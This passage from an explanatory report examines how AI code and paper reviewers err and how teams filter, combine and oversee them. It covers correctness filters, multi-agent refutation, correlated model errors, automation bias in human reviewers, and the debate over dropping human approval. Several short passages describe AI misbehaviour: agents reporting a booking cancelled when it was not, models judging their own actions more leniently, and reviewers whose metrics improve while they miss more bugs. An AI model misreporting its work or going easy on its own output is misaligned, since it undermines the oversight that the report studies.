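| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The drop in wrong rejections is far too large to be chance, but the small changes in accepted bugs are less certain. The filter only reverses rejections, so it can't reduce the number of buggy programs accepted, yet Gemini's rate of accepting them on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%. The before and after figures probably come from separate runs, in which the model's verdicts varied.

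Farrag ran the same filter on the six newer models. They rejected supposedly correct Python programs 195 times, and the filter reversed only 62 of these rejections (32%). But many of the other rejections were right. In 82 cases the program and the fix gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag compared these outputs with the written requirement and found that the fix matched it in 57 cases and the original program in two. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs that nobody had shown to be defective.

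#### How good the tests have to be

When the filter drops a correct objection, it turns a detected bug into a false endorsement. How often this happens depends on the tests. Farrag first ran the filter with the broken MBPP tests as published, and it reversed 19 correct rejections of buggy programs. With working tests, it reversed 11. The eight extra mistakes in the first run were all on MBPP.

Running tests mattered more than having many of them. When Farrag used only the examples printed in the requirement, the models' rate of wrong rejections fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full hidden tests. The full tests made little difference because 39 of the 62 reversals came from comparing the two programs' outputs on generated inputs. A team with few tests could therefore still use the filter on short functions like these. It would be harder to use on a change to a payment system,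 where the existing tests may not cover the new behavior and nobody can safely try random inputs.

Even widely used tests can be weak. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined the official tests for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. For each task, the researchers made slightly wrong versions of the correct sequence of actions by leaving out one step or changing one value. The tests rejected every wrong version for 89 tasks, but only about half of them for another 33. For 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing received full marks. A team can check its own tests in the same way, by removing one line at a time from working code and seeing whether any test fails.

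Having a model write the missing tests may bring back the original problem. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write such tests, and the ones that ran erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Agarwal describes a test program that seemed to confirm a leak in the encryption library wolfSSL but had only detected its own calculation.

The results of these checks should decide the outcome instead of going back to the reviewer as advice. When Farrag showed the models how each program performed on the requirement's own examples, wrong rejections fell by only 1.5 points. With corrected labels, the drop was 0.4 points, which could be chance.

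Jin and Chen's filter works only on code with a proposed fix. *CIVER* (2026) extends the idea to comments in ordinary language. It trains on how a critique's score changes when someone repairs the fault the critique describes, compared with how it changes after an unrelated edit to the code. If the fault is real, only the repair should change the score much.

### Computing or looking up the fact

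Many false statements by AI reviewers concern facts that a program can check in seconds, such as whether a file exists or whether a column of numbers adds up. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had OpenAI and Google models review programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. In 136 of the 1,995 comments that did not match a planted error, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature did not exist, probably because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A search of the tool's documentation would settle each of these claims. The count is approximate because Song sorted the comments by keyword and nobody checked the result.

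The lookup must use the record itself, not someone's account of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it, and only the database shows whether it did. When the conversation and the database conflict, they therefore go by the database. For citations, the filter should make the reviewer open the cited paper, as Skepthical always did.

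The filter also needs the reference date, or a lookup today would let through the advice to replace Java 21 with Java 25.

Lookups do little to catch false endorsement or contradiction. OpenCode's praise for the folder structure and Codex's advice to keep Python 3.10 would both have passed a lookup, because the facts behind them were correct.

### Asking a second model to refute the finding

A second model can examine any finding, including one about a judgment or an argument in prose. Agarwal built a whole procedure around this in *Refute-or-Promote*, and used it for 31 days in early 2026 on seven targets, including encryption libraries and the C++ standard. After several agents had searched for possible flaws, each candidate went through four stages:

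1. **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real. Two others try to refute it, and see only the claim, not the first agent's reasoning.
2. **Stage B.** Two agents argue for the flaw and three against. Some know the full history, and others start with almost nothing.
3. **Stage C.** An agent runs a test that should show the flaw. Others attack the severity rating, which they lowered in eight of nine cases.
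4. **Stage D.** A model from a different company criticizes the finding from a short summary.

Of about 171 candidate security flaws, about 36 survived. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates, and Stage B removed about 42% of the rest. This breakdown is only approximate, because these two stages would account for practically all of the roughly 135 removals, yet Agarwal also credits Stage D with about five. Agarwal assigned removals to stages afterwards because the procedure had changed during the campaign. On the two targets that used the settled version, the procedure removed 25 of 30 candidates.

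It is unclear how many of the 36 surviving findings were real. Agarwal's list of results includes four vulnerabilities with official identifiers, eight other security fixes that projects accepted, and some results still under review. Agarwal also selected the targets and overruled the agents when necessary, so the procedure might not work as well without an expert.

#### The flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist

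Stage C exists because of a failure in the first campaign against OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The agents reported a "padding oracle" in the part that handles encrypted messages. An attacker exploits this kind of flaw by sending many altered messages and comparing the program's responses. If messages that decrypt to a valid format get a different response from the others, the attacker can gradually work out the secret content.

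Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the flaw was real. Ten of them had the job of checking it, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter. Then a fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

All the agents had wrongly assumed that a validly formatted message would yield the real key. An altered message yields a wrong key even when its format is valid, and that key fails a later check in the same way as an invalid message does. Running the program could expose this error, but adding more agents with the same assumption could not.

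Agents can also agree to reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a color-management library, they unanimously dismissed an overflow because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. An agent with a different task later found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the flaw received an official identifier. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the procedure discarded.

#### Filtering warnings at Tencent

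*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The study used 433 warnings from the company's static analyzer, a program that searches code for likely bugs without running it. Tencent's developers and reviewers had already found that 105 of the warnings were real bugs and 328 were false alarms.

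Four language models judged the warnings, first with a plain prompt. The most effective method, LLM4PFA, gave them more information. If the analyzer warns that a line may divide by zero, LLM4PFA collects the conditions that must hold for the program to reach that line with a zero divisor, and an agent works out whether they can all be true at once.

| Model | Plain prompt: false alarms removed | Plain prompt: real bugs discarded | LLM4PFA: false alarms removed | LLM4PFA: real bugs discarded |
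|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 98% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 17% | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 52% | 38% | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 16% | 95% | 14% |

With a plain prompt, the models filtered findings poorly. GPT-4o discarded a third of the real bugs and let through more than half of the false alarms. A second model evidently needs facts about the program as well as an instruction to be skeptical.

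LLM4PFA was much better, but it still discarded between 13 and 26 of the 105 real bugs. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed bug does. A person at Tencent needs 10 to 20 minutes to check a warning. With Claude, the filter removed about 308 false alarms, which saves 51 to 103 hours, and discarded about 13 real bugs. It is therefore worth using if the harm from a missed bug is equivalent, on average, to less than about four to eight hours of work. Replacing Claude with GPT-4o would clearly be worse, because it would remove only another 13 false alarms and lose about 14 more real bugs.

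Du and colleagues conclude that such a filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of manual review, but not both. The results may somewhat overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers excluded warnings with incomplete code and warnings the reviewers could not resolve. The warnings also came from a rule-based program, and a language model's false alarms may be harder for another language model to detect, since both may make the same reasoning error.

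### Requiring a quotation

The easiest check is to require the reviewer to quote the passage it objects to and have a program search the source for those exact words. This catches invented passages, but the reviewer can still draw a false conclusion from a real quotation. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested had to supply quotations with every claim, and scientists still judged 14% to 18% of their criticisms "not correct". A quotation also cannot show that something is missing from the work.

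A quotation can still be a starting point for stronger checks. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes PRGuard, a security reviewer that first describes a change and collects evidence from the repository. Only then does it propose vulnerabilities and check them against that evidence. A fixed rule turns the results into a verdict. Any filter needs a similar last step, because otherwise a review might still reject a change after the filter has removed every reason to do so.

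### Combining two reviewers

A team can also have two reviewers examine the same work separately and compare their findings. Suppose that each catches 70% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound items, and that their mistakes are independent. Both miss a flaw 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so a team that accepts findings from either reviewer catches 91% of flaws. But it also gets a false alarm on 19% of sound items, because both reviewers pass only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. A team that requires both to report a finding catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of flaws and gets false alarms on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of sound items.

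Requiring reviewers to agree reduces false alarms when the rule applies to objections, and false endorsements when it applies to approvals. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that several agents must agree before a change is approved. Any one of them can then block it, so two such reviewers would stop 91% of flawed changes and 19% of sound ones.

#### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Real reviewers' mistakes are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

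For *k* judges with an average correlation *c*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A few of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make all the models look wrong together.

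In the table, this correlation increases the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw from 9% to about 17%, and the chance that both raise a false alarm on a sound item from 1% to 4.5%.

| Rule | Flaws caught, independent | Flaws caught, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Accept a finding from either | 91% | 83% | 19% | 15.5% |
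| Require both | 49% | 57% | 1% | 4.5% |

Correlation between two reviewers does the most harm when their agreement is used to filter out false alarms. Among 1,000 items, 200 of them flawed, independent reviewers would jointly report 98 flaws and 8 false alarms, so 92% of their joint reports would be right. Correlated reviewers would jointly report 114 flaws and 36 false alarms, which lowers that share to 76%. This is still better than the 64% for a single reviewer. However, the correlation used here comes from a different task and may not be the same for reviews.

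Song's experiment gives a more direct estimate. In one comparison, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found about 96. This implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' detections, not far from Kohli's figure.

Two Claude sessions together found 64 errors, and GPT-5.4 found as many in a single review. Some of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude sessions therefore came from adding a better reviewer, so it doesn't show that teams should always mix models. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many errors as the mixed pair (76 compared with 82, on the 29 items where all the reviews succeeded), and the difference could be chance. Song's scoring program may also have undercounted Claude's detections, because it compared keywords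 with descriptions in Korean and most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English.

Using a model from a different company to check findings reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the problem could grow as models improve. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a cheaper and faster model for scoring work against set criteria.

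This fits the overlap that Kim and colleagues found among AI reviewers' criticisms. Even so, pooling many systems can catch considerably more errors. In Litvak's test, pooling caught 93 of 100 errors, though the number of additional false alarms is unknown.

#### Whether models go easy on their own work

A model that reviews its own code may miss the same problems it missed while writing it, and may also be too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged the same action less harshly when the context implied that they had taken it themselves. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions, where a reviewer most needs to object.

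Evidence that models prefer their own work in a blind comparison is weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Style, Not Self* (2026) controlled for this by adding neutral judges. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and even DeepSeek chose Haiku's code about 64% of the time. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for documented code. After the researchers gave all the code the same style, no model showed a significant preference for its own.

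Song found that Claude reviewed its own work little better in a fresh session than in the conversation where it had written the work. On a combined measure of detection and precision, Claude scored 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a fresh session and not mentioning who wrote the work is still a sensible precaution, because it takes almost no effort.

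A team choosing a second reviewer should therefore test the actual pair on planted errors and clean copies instead of relying on the models' different names. If the reviewers also edit the code, the team can follow *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which evaluates the final program and counts the programs a review repaired separately from those it broke.

### Flaws that no filter can find

Of these measures, only a second reviewer can find new flaws, because it searches the work again. A filter checks only what the first reviewer wrote, so it can remove false alarms and fabricated findings but can't find flaws the first reviewer missed.

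A filter that discards some real findings slightly raises the risk that an item without comments is flawed. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 items are flawed, and that a reviewer catches 140 of them and raises false alarms on 80 sound items. A filter as good as the one with Claude at Tencent would leave about 123 correct findings and 5 false alarms. Almost every remaining comment would be right, so the reviews would look much more reliable. But unreported flaws would rise from 60 to 77, and the risk that an item without comments is flawed would rise from 7.7% to 8.8%.

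To find more flaws, a team has to search in a different way. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) compared two methods on eleven web applications. In one, a language model looked for bugs directly. In the other, the model only prepared the code for symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs that would send a program down each possible path. Both methods counted only bugs that they could reproduce. The direct search found 1,824 bugs and symbolic execution found only 221, but the direct search missed a third of those 221. Most of the missed bugs involved unusual inputs that are easy to overlook when reading code.

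## How people decide when the reviewer is wrong or silent

When the reviewer misses a flaw, the person who reads the review and decides what happens to the work may still find it, or the review may make them less likely to look.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in aviation and task monitoring in which this bias led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system had failed to flag. It can therefore make false endorsements, contradictions and silence more harmful. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. In a review, it leads people to concentrate on the places the machine pointed to and search the rest less carefully.

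### What a false endorsement costs

Suppose a batch of changes contains 50 flaws. An AI reviewer reports 35 of them and approves the code that contains the other 15. (All figures here are invented.) A person who catches 60% of flaws unaided would let 6 of the 15 through. If the AI's approval lowers the catch rate to 40%, the person lets 9 through. False endorsement therefore lets through three more flaws than silence would, provided that silence leaves the person as careful as before.

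The reviewer may still be worth using. Without it, the person would let through 20 of the 50 flaws, compared with 9 with it, assuming that the person acts on all 35 reports. But a reviewer that detected only 12% of the flaws would miss 44, and the person would let about 26 of them through, six more than with no AI review. If a person catches a share *u* of flaws unaided and a share *v* of the flaws that the AI missed, the AI reviewer reduces the number that get through only if its detection rate is above

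(*u* − *v*) / (1 − *v*).

In the example, this threshold is one third. The formula assumes that the flaws the AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the flaws it catches.

A wrong objection takes time to check, and if nobody checks it, the author may damage correct work. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) described people introducing problems when they changed code to follow an AI comment that looked plausible but made no sense.

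### Code review with and without AI comments

In the closest controlled experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional developers review small Java and Python programs with planted issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs. The developers wrote 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a GPT-4 review, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote these complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic. The AI's detection rate is out of date because the experiment used GPT-4, but people's reactions may have changed less.

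| Starting point | Planted issues in the final review (median) | All issues reported (average) | Time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| A complete review | usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who started from those reviews added very few. If they kept every planted issue GPT-4 had found, they caught only about 14% of those it had missed (8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Developers working alone caught about half of all the issues, so the help from GPT-4 and the reduced searching canceled each other out. The 14% is a rough estimate because it combines an average with a median, and the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

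The developers' comments show that those who started from GPT-4's reviews searched less widely. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working alone, and different developers in the GPT-4 group tended to comment on the same lines. The GPT-4 group also kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. Two outside developers rated the additional issues from GPT-4 as less severe, on average, than the planted ones. So the GPT-4 group's longer reviews contained more minor issues but no more of the serious ones.

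This is good evidence of anchoring, but it doesn't separate the effect of silence from the effect of false endorsement. GPT-4 sometimes praised code, for example by calling a method's logic "sound", and the analysis doesn't distinguish issues in praised code from issues in code that GPT-4 never mentioned.

The AI reviews did not save time either. Developers took longer with them, even with the complete and correct review, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code, though the differences in the table are not statistically significant. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar result from a randomized trial at Meta, which tested a tool that turns a human reviewer's comment into a suggested patch for the author. Reviewers who saw the patches felt responsible for checking them, and total review time rose by 3%, which could be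 chance. Meta then made the patches less prominent, so that reviewers could concentrate on the review and look at a patch only if they wanted to.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered questions about AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. Checking a comment can expose a false alarm, but not a flaw that the AI never mentioned. The comments also helped 57% understand the change or decide where to look, which could easily lead to anchoring. At least half the time, 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues found strategies that developers considered helpful for most other problems with AI review, but none for this one.

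### Wrong or uncertain advice compared with none

To measure the harm from an AI's mistakes, an experiment needs a group that receives no advice. The best example comes from fact-checking rather than code or papers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 political headlines, half true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact-check by GPT-3.5. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

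GPT-3.5 wrongly called four true headlines false, a contradiction that lowered belief in them by 12.75 percentage points. It expressed uncertainty about two false headlines, which raised belief in them by 9.12 points. Readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that the story was plausible. An abstention can therefore do more harm than silence, although a result from two headlines needs repeating. GPT-3.5 never called a false headline true, so the experiment did not test false endorsement.

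GPT-3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but people who saw its fact-checks were no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks improved this ability by about 18 points.

Participants in such experiments have little at stake and often know little about the subject, which probably makes them easier to mislead than professional reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias in similar conditions found much less of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified airplanes with a decision aid. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both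 groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A team that trains people only to distrust an AI reviewer could therefore lose more correct findings than it gains in caught errors.

### Judging the work before seeing the AI's opinion

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well experts notice when an AI misjudges someone else's work. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

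| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 44% |
| Too much praise caught (9 errors) | 51% |
| Too much criticism caught (17 errors) | 40% |
| Correct scores wrongly doubted | 10% |
| Revised scores on planted errors that moved toward the error | 17% |

An error counted as caught if the expert chose 1 or 2 on the five-point agreement scale, so a neutral 3 was a miss. Even so, 44% is low for experts who could verify every error from the video and had already judged the same point themselves. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

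The planted errors did much less damage to the experts' own scores. The experts gave 312 scores on the points with planted errors and revised 21% of them, or about 66. If 17% of those revisions moved toward the planted error, the AI misled the experts in about 11 of the 312 cases. In most of the others, the experts kept their original scores, whether or not they had noticed the error.

The experts' average error on unaltered points also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw the AI's opinion. No group rescored the videos without AI, so the improvement may partly reflect practice. The improvement was also smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10, when Dong and colleagues used only the experts' initial scores as the reference.

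The rate of misled scores was probably low because the experts had committed to a judgment before the AI could influence them. No experiment in code or paper review has tested this directly, so the nearest evidence comes from medical image reading. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample and then received AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases (7%), and correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

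The effects were far larger in mammography. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of 40 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice relative to silence, because the comparison is with right advice rather than no advice. The order in which people saw the advice is only one possible reason the pathologists were harder to mislead, since the tasks also differed.

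Tufano and colleagues likewise recommend showing the AI's code review only after a person has submitted comments. This won't save time, but it keeps the person's search for problems independent of the AI.

#### Reviewers who received AI feedback

The disadvantage of giving people AI feedback only after they finish is that they may not want to reopen their work. ICLR tried this approach in 2025 with an AI tool that commented on reviews. After a reviewer submitted a review, the tool privately pointed out vague remarks, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the feedback.

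In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of these reviewers and interviewed nine. Of the 51, 78.4% considered revising their reviews and 56.9% did so. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. The survey probably attracted unusually committed reviewers, since in the conference's own trial, with more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised only about a quarter.

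Reviewers mostly used the feedback to add explanations, clarify their wording and give authors more specific requests. One said that some of the language had changed, but not the decisions. Reviewers ignored advice that seemed generic, such as suggestions to add more references. Some resented being corrected after they had finished. One compared the tool to a critic and said it had told him to ask why the authors had not done an experiment, although his review already explained why they should add it.

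These reactions suggest that reviewers who have already formed an opinion are fairly well protected from bad AI advice, but may also dismiss good advice. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the feedback was correct, so the study can't show how often either happened.

The AAAI-26 conference, whose AI reviews appeared alongside human ones, also surveyed its committee members. Biswas and colleagues report that only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said it had not. They also report that 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. But people can't easily report flaws they never looked for, so a survey is a weak test of anchoring.

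### The missing comparison

These studies can replace some of the example's invented figures. The 60% for an unaided person could become the 50% from Tufano and colleagues' experiment, at least for small programs. Their results also suggest that people may catch far fewer of the flaws that an AI review leaves out. No study here measures the share of flaws that people catch after an AI has specifically approved the flawed code, which the example puts at 40%. EduPanel comes closest, but its experts judged the AI's scores after forming their own.

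The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would give developers the same code with the same planted flaw and randomly assign them to receive no AI review, a review that didn't mention the flaw, one that praised the flawed code, or one that abstained. Comparing the praise and silence groups would show the effect of a false endorsement, and comparing the silence and no-review groups would show the effect of anchoring. The researchers would need roughly 100 independent judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers, including automation bias and fatigue.

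### Who signs off

Without those figures, software teams disagree about whether a person still has to approve each change. *The End of Code Review*, a position paper by Martin Monperrus, argues that coding agents can replace mandatory human inspection. In his view, people can't keep up with the volume of AI-written code, so they approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives only the appearance of assurance. He would require several agents to agree before a change goes through, train them to abstain when unsure, and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Some companies go further. StrongDM, a software company quoted by Newman and colleagues, instructs its agents that people must not review code.

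On the other side, guidelines from the security organization OWASP and from Debian require human review of every change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, agree with Monperrus that approval without understanding is meaningless, but draw the opposite conclusion. They want independent auditors to question the people responsible for AI-written work, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, development would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, but have not yet tested whether the audits have the same effect.

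#### How well agents replace a human reviewer

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. On 1,000 changes to open-source projects, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Five months earlier, the best rate had been 47.7%.

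The agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, so removing those reviewers would have let some bugs through. But it also caught 64.2% of the bugs that the original review missed and people found only after the merge. The benchmark can't show whether agents or people catch more bugs overall, because it includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. It also doesn't count false alarms.

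Consensus among AI reviewers is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. In CRBugBench, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% for about 10% more. For paper review, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared how well average human and AI review scores predicted which of 8,015 papers ICLR accepted in 2026. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time, AI scores 71%, and the two combined 88%. Human scores had an advantage because people also made the decisions, but the result favors combining human and AI reviews over replacing people with more AI reviews.

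The option to abstain protects a team only when the agent uses it, and GPT-5.1 usually didn't in the earlier test with unsupported weaknesses. Under Monperrus's proposal, a routine change reaches a person only if an agent flags it, so if an agent confidently endorsed a buggy change, nobody would notice until the bug caused trouble.

#### How much a human approval adds

The evidence also supports part of Monperrus's criticism. Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews found few of the planted issues it had missed, so a person who reads the AI review and then clicks "approve" may add little. Newman and colleagues found that 35% of developers reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time, and 41% felt pressure to review faster that often. Developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. One interviewee said that many people rubber-stamp changes.

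However, hurried review does not necessarily let more bugs through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The paper describes the result as only suggestive, because its data did not show whether a fix concerned the same code. It also did not compare changes approved by humans with changes approved by AI.

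Developers working alone still found half of the planted issues, which is a reason to change how people review rather than to remove them. Required human approval is most useful when the person examines the change before reading the AI's comments and must be able to explain it. Few teams could do this for every change, so they have to choose which changes need it. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes matching human oversight to the regulatory risk of the code, much as different levels of driving automation require different amounts of driver attention.

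In CRBugBench, agents did worse on large changes that mixed different kinds of files and on bugs that required an understanding of distant parts of the code. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. A team could reasonably let agents approve small, well-tested changes that are easy to undo, once it has measured their false endorsement rate on its own code. For a change to how a bank calculates interest, the current evidence favors having a person review the change before approving it.

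## Tracking errors once the reviewer is in use

Developers may react to an AI reviewer's comments, change the code, close the discussion or do nothing. Companies count these responses because they are easy to collect. But nearly all of them concern comments the reviewer made, so they provide little information about flaws it approved or did not mention.

### What the companies measure

| Signal | What it shows | What it can't separate |
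|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the people who reacted liked the comment | True comments from plausible ones |
| Code change after a comment | Whether the author acted on it | Needed fixes from obedience to bad advice |
| Comment marked incorrect | Whether someone thought it was wrong and took the time to say so | True comments from unchecked ones |
| Bug fix or reversal after the merge | Whether a flaw got through and somebody found it | Sound code from code with undiscovered bugs |

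At OpenAI, the Codex reviewer checks every internal pull request. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change the code after 52.7% of its comments, often with help from Codex. The rate was 46% for pull requests that Codex had generated and 53% for human ones. More than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive, but the company does not say how many comments got a reaction.

OpenAI uses the comparison to check whether Codex, which both writes and reviews code, has become worse at criticizing its own work. It considers the two rates similar enough to be reassuring. But if Codex misses the same flaw both when writing and when reviewing, it makes no comment, and neither rate changes. OpenAI's test on known bugs addresses this more directly. In that test, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code.

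Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer in which several agents search for bugs in parallel, try to verify what they find, and rank the remaining bugs by severity before posting them. The company says that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, and that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. The reviewer does not approve changes, so it cannot wrongly approve a pull request, but it can still miss a bug.

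GitHub tracks reactions to Copilot's comments and whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging. Since August 2026, according to GitHub, a developer who closes a Copilot comment can also give a reason: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". This is useful because a plain "resolved" could mean any of the three. Administrators can also see how many of Copilot's suggestions developers applied, sorted by type of problem (GitHub, *Copilot code review comment types now in usage metrics API*, 2026). A team could notice from these counts, for example, that developers apply most suggestions about documentation but few about security.

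Of these signals, only later bug fixes can expose a false endorsement. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need a follow-up fix, but they give no figures. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, the rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat while AI review overtook human review, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. That is mildly reassuring about writing, testing and reviewing combined, but it can't show how many flaws the AI reviewer let through, since better tests or code could have made up for worse reviews.

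### Errors that the signals miss

A false endorsement leaves no comment for a developer to mark as incorrect, and 29% of Copilot reviews contain no comments. If a reviewer stopped reporting its less certain findings, the share of its comments marked incorrect would probably fall, and the company's dashboard would show an improvement even if it missed more bugs.

Wrong comments can also count as successes. If an author follows bad advice, the code changes and the discussion closes with the reason "Addressed". This is especially likely when the author passes the comment to a coding agent to implement.

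A developer may reject a comment that is right. In a talk about the Codex reviewer, Trębacz said she had dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour of investigation that Codex was correct. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. A comment marked "Incorrect" therefore needs a second opinion before it counts as a reviewer error.

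A comment that no one has marked may be unread. GitHub now separates people who actively use Copilot's reviews from those who receive them automatically and do not engage with them (*Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users*, 2026). A team can use this distinction to avoid treating passive users' silence as agreement.

Suppose a reviewer makes 10,000 comments and developers mark 80 of them as incorrect. The reported error rate is 0.8%. That is the true rate if developers marked every wrong comment, but if they marked only one in ten, the true rate is 8%. Readers can't tell from the reported rate which is closer, and Anthropic has not published how many of its findings engineers checked.

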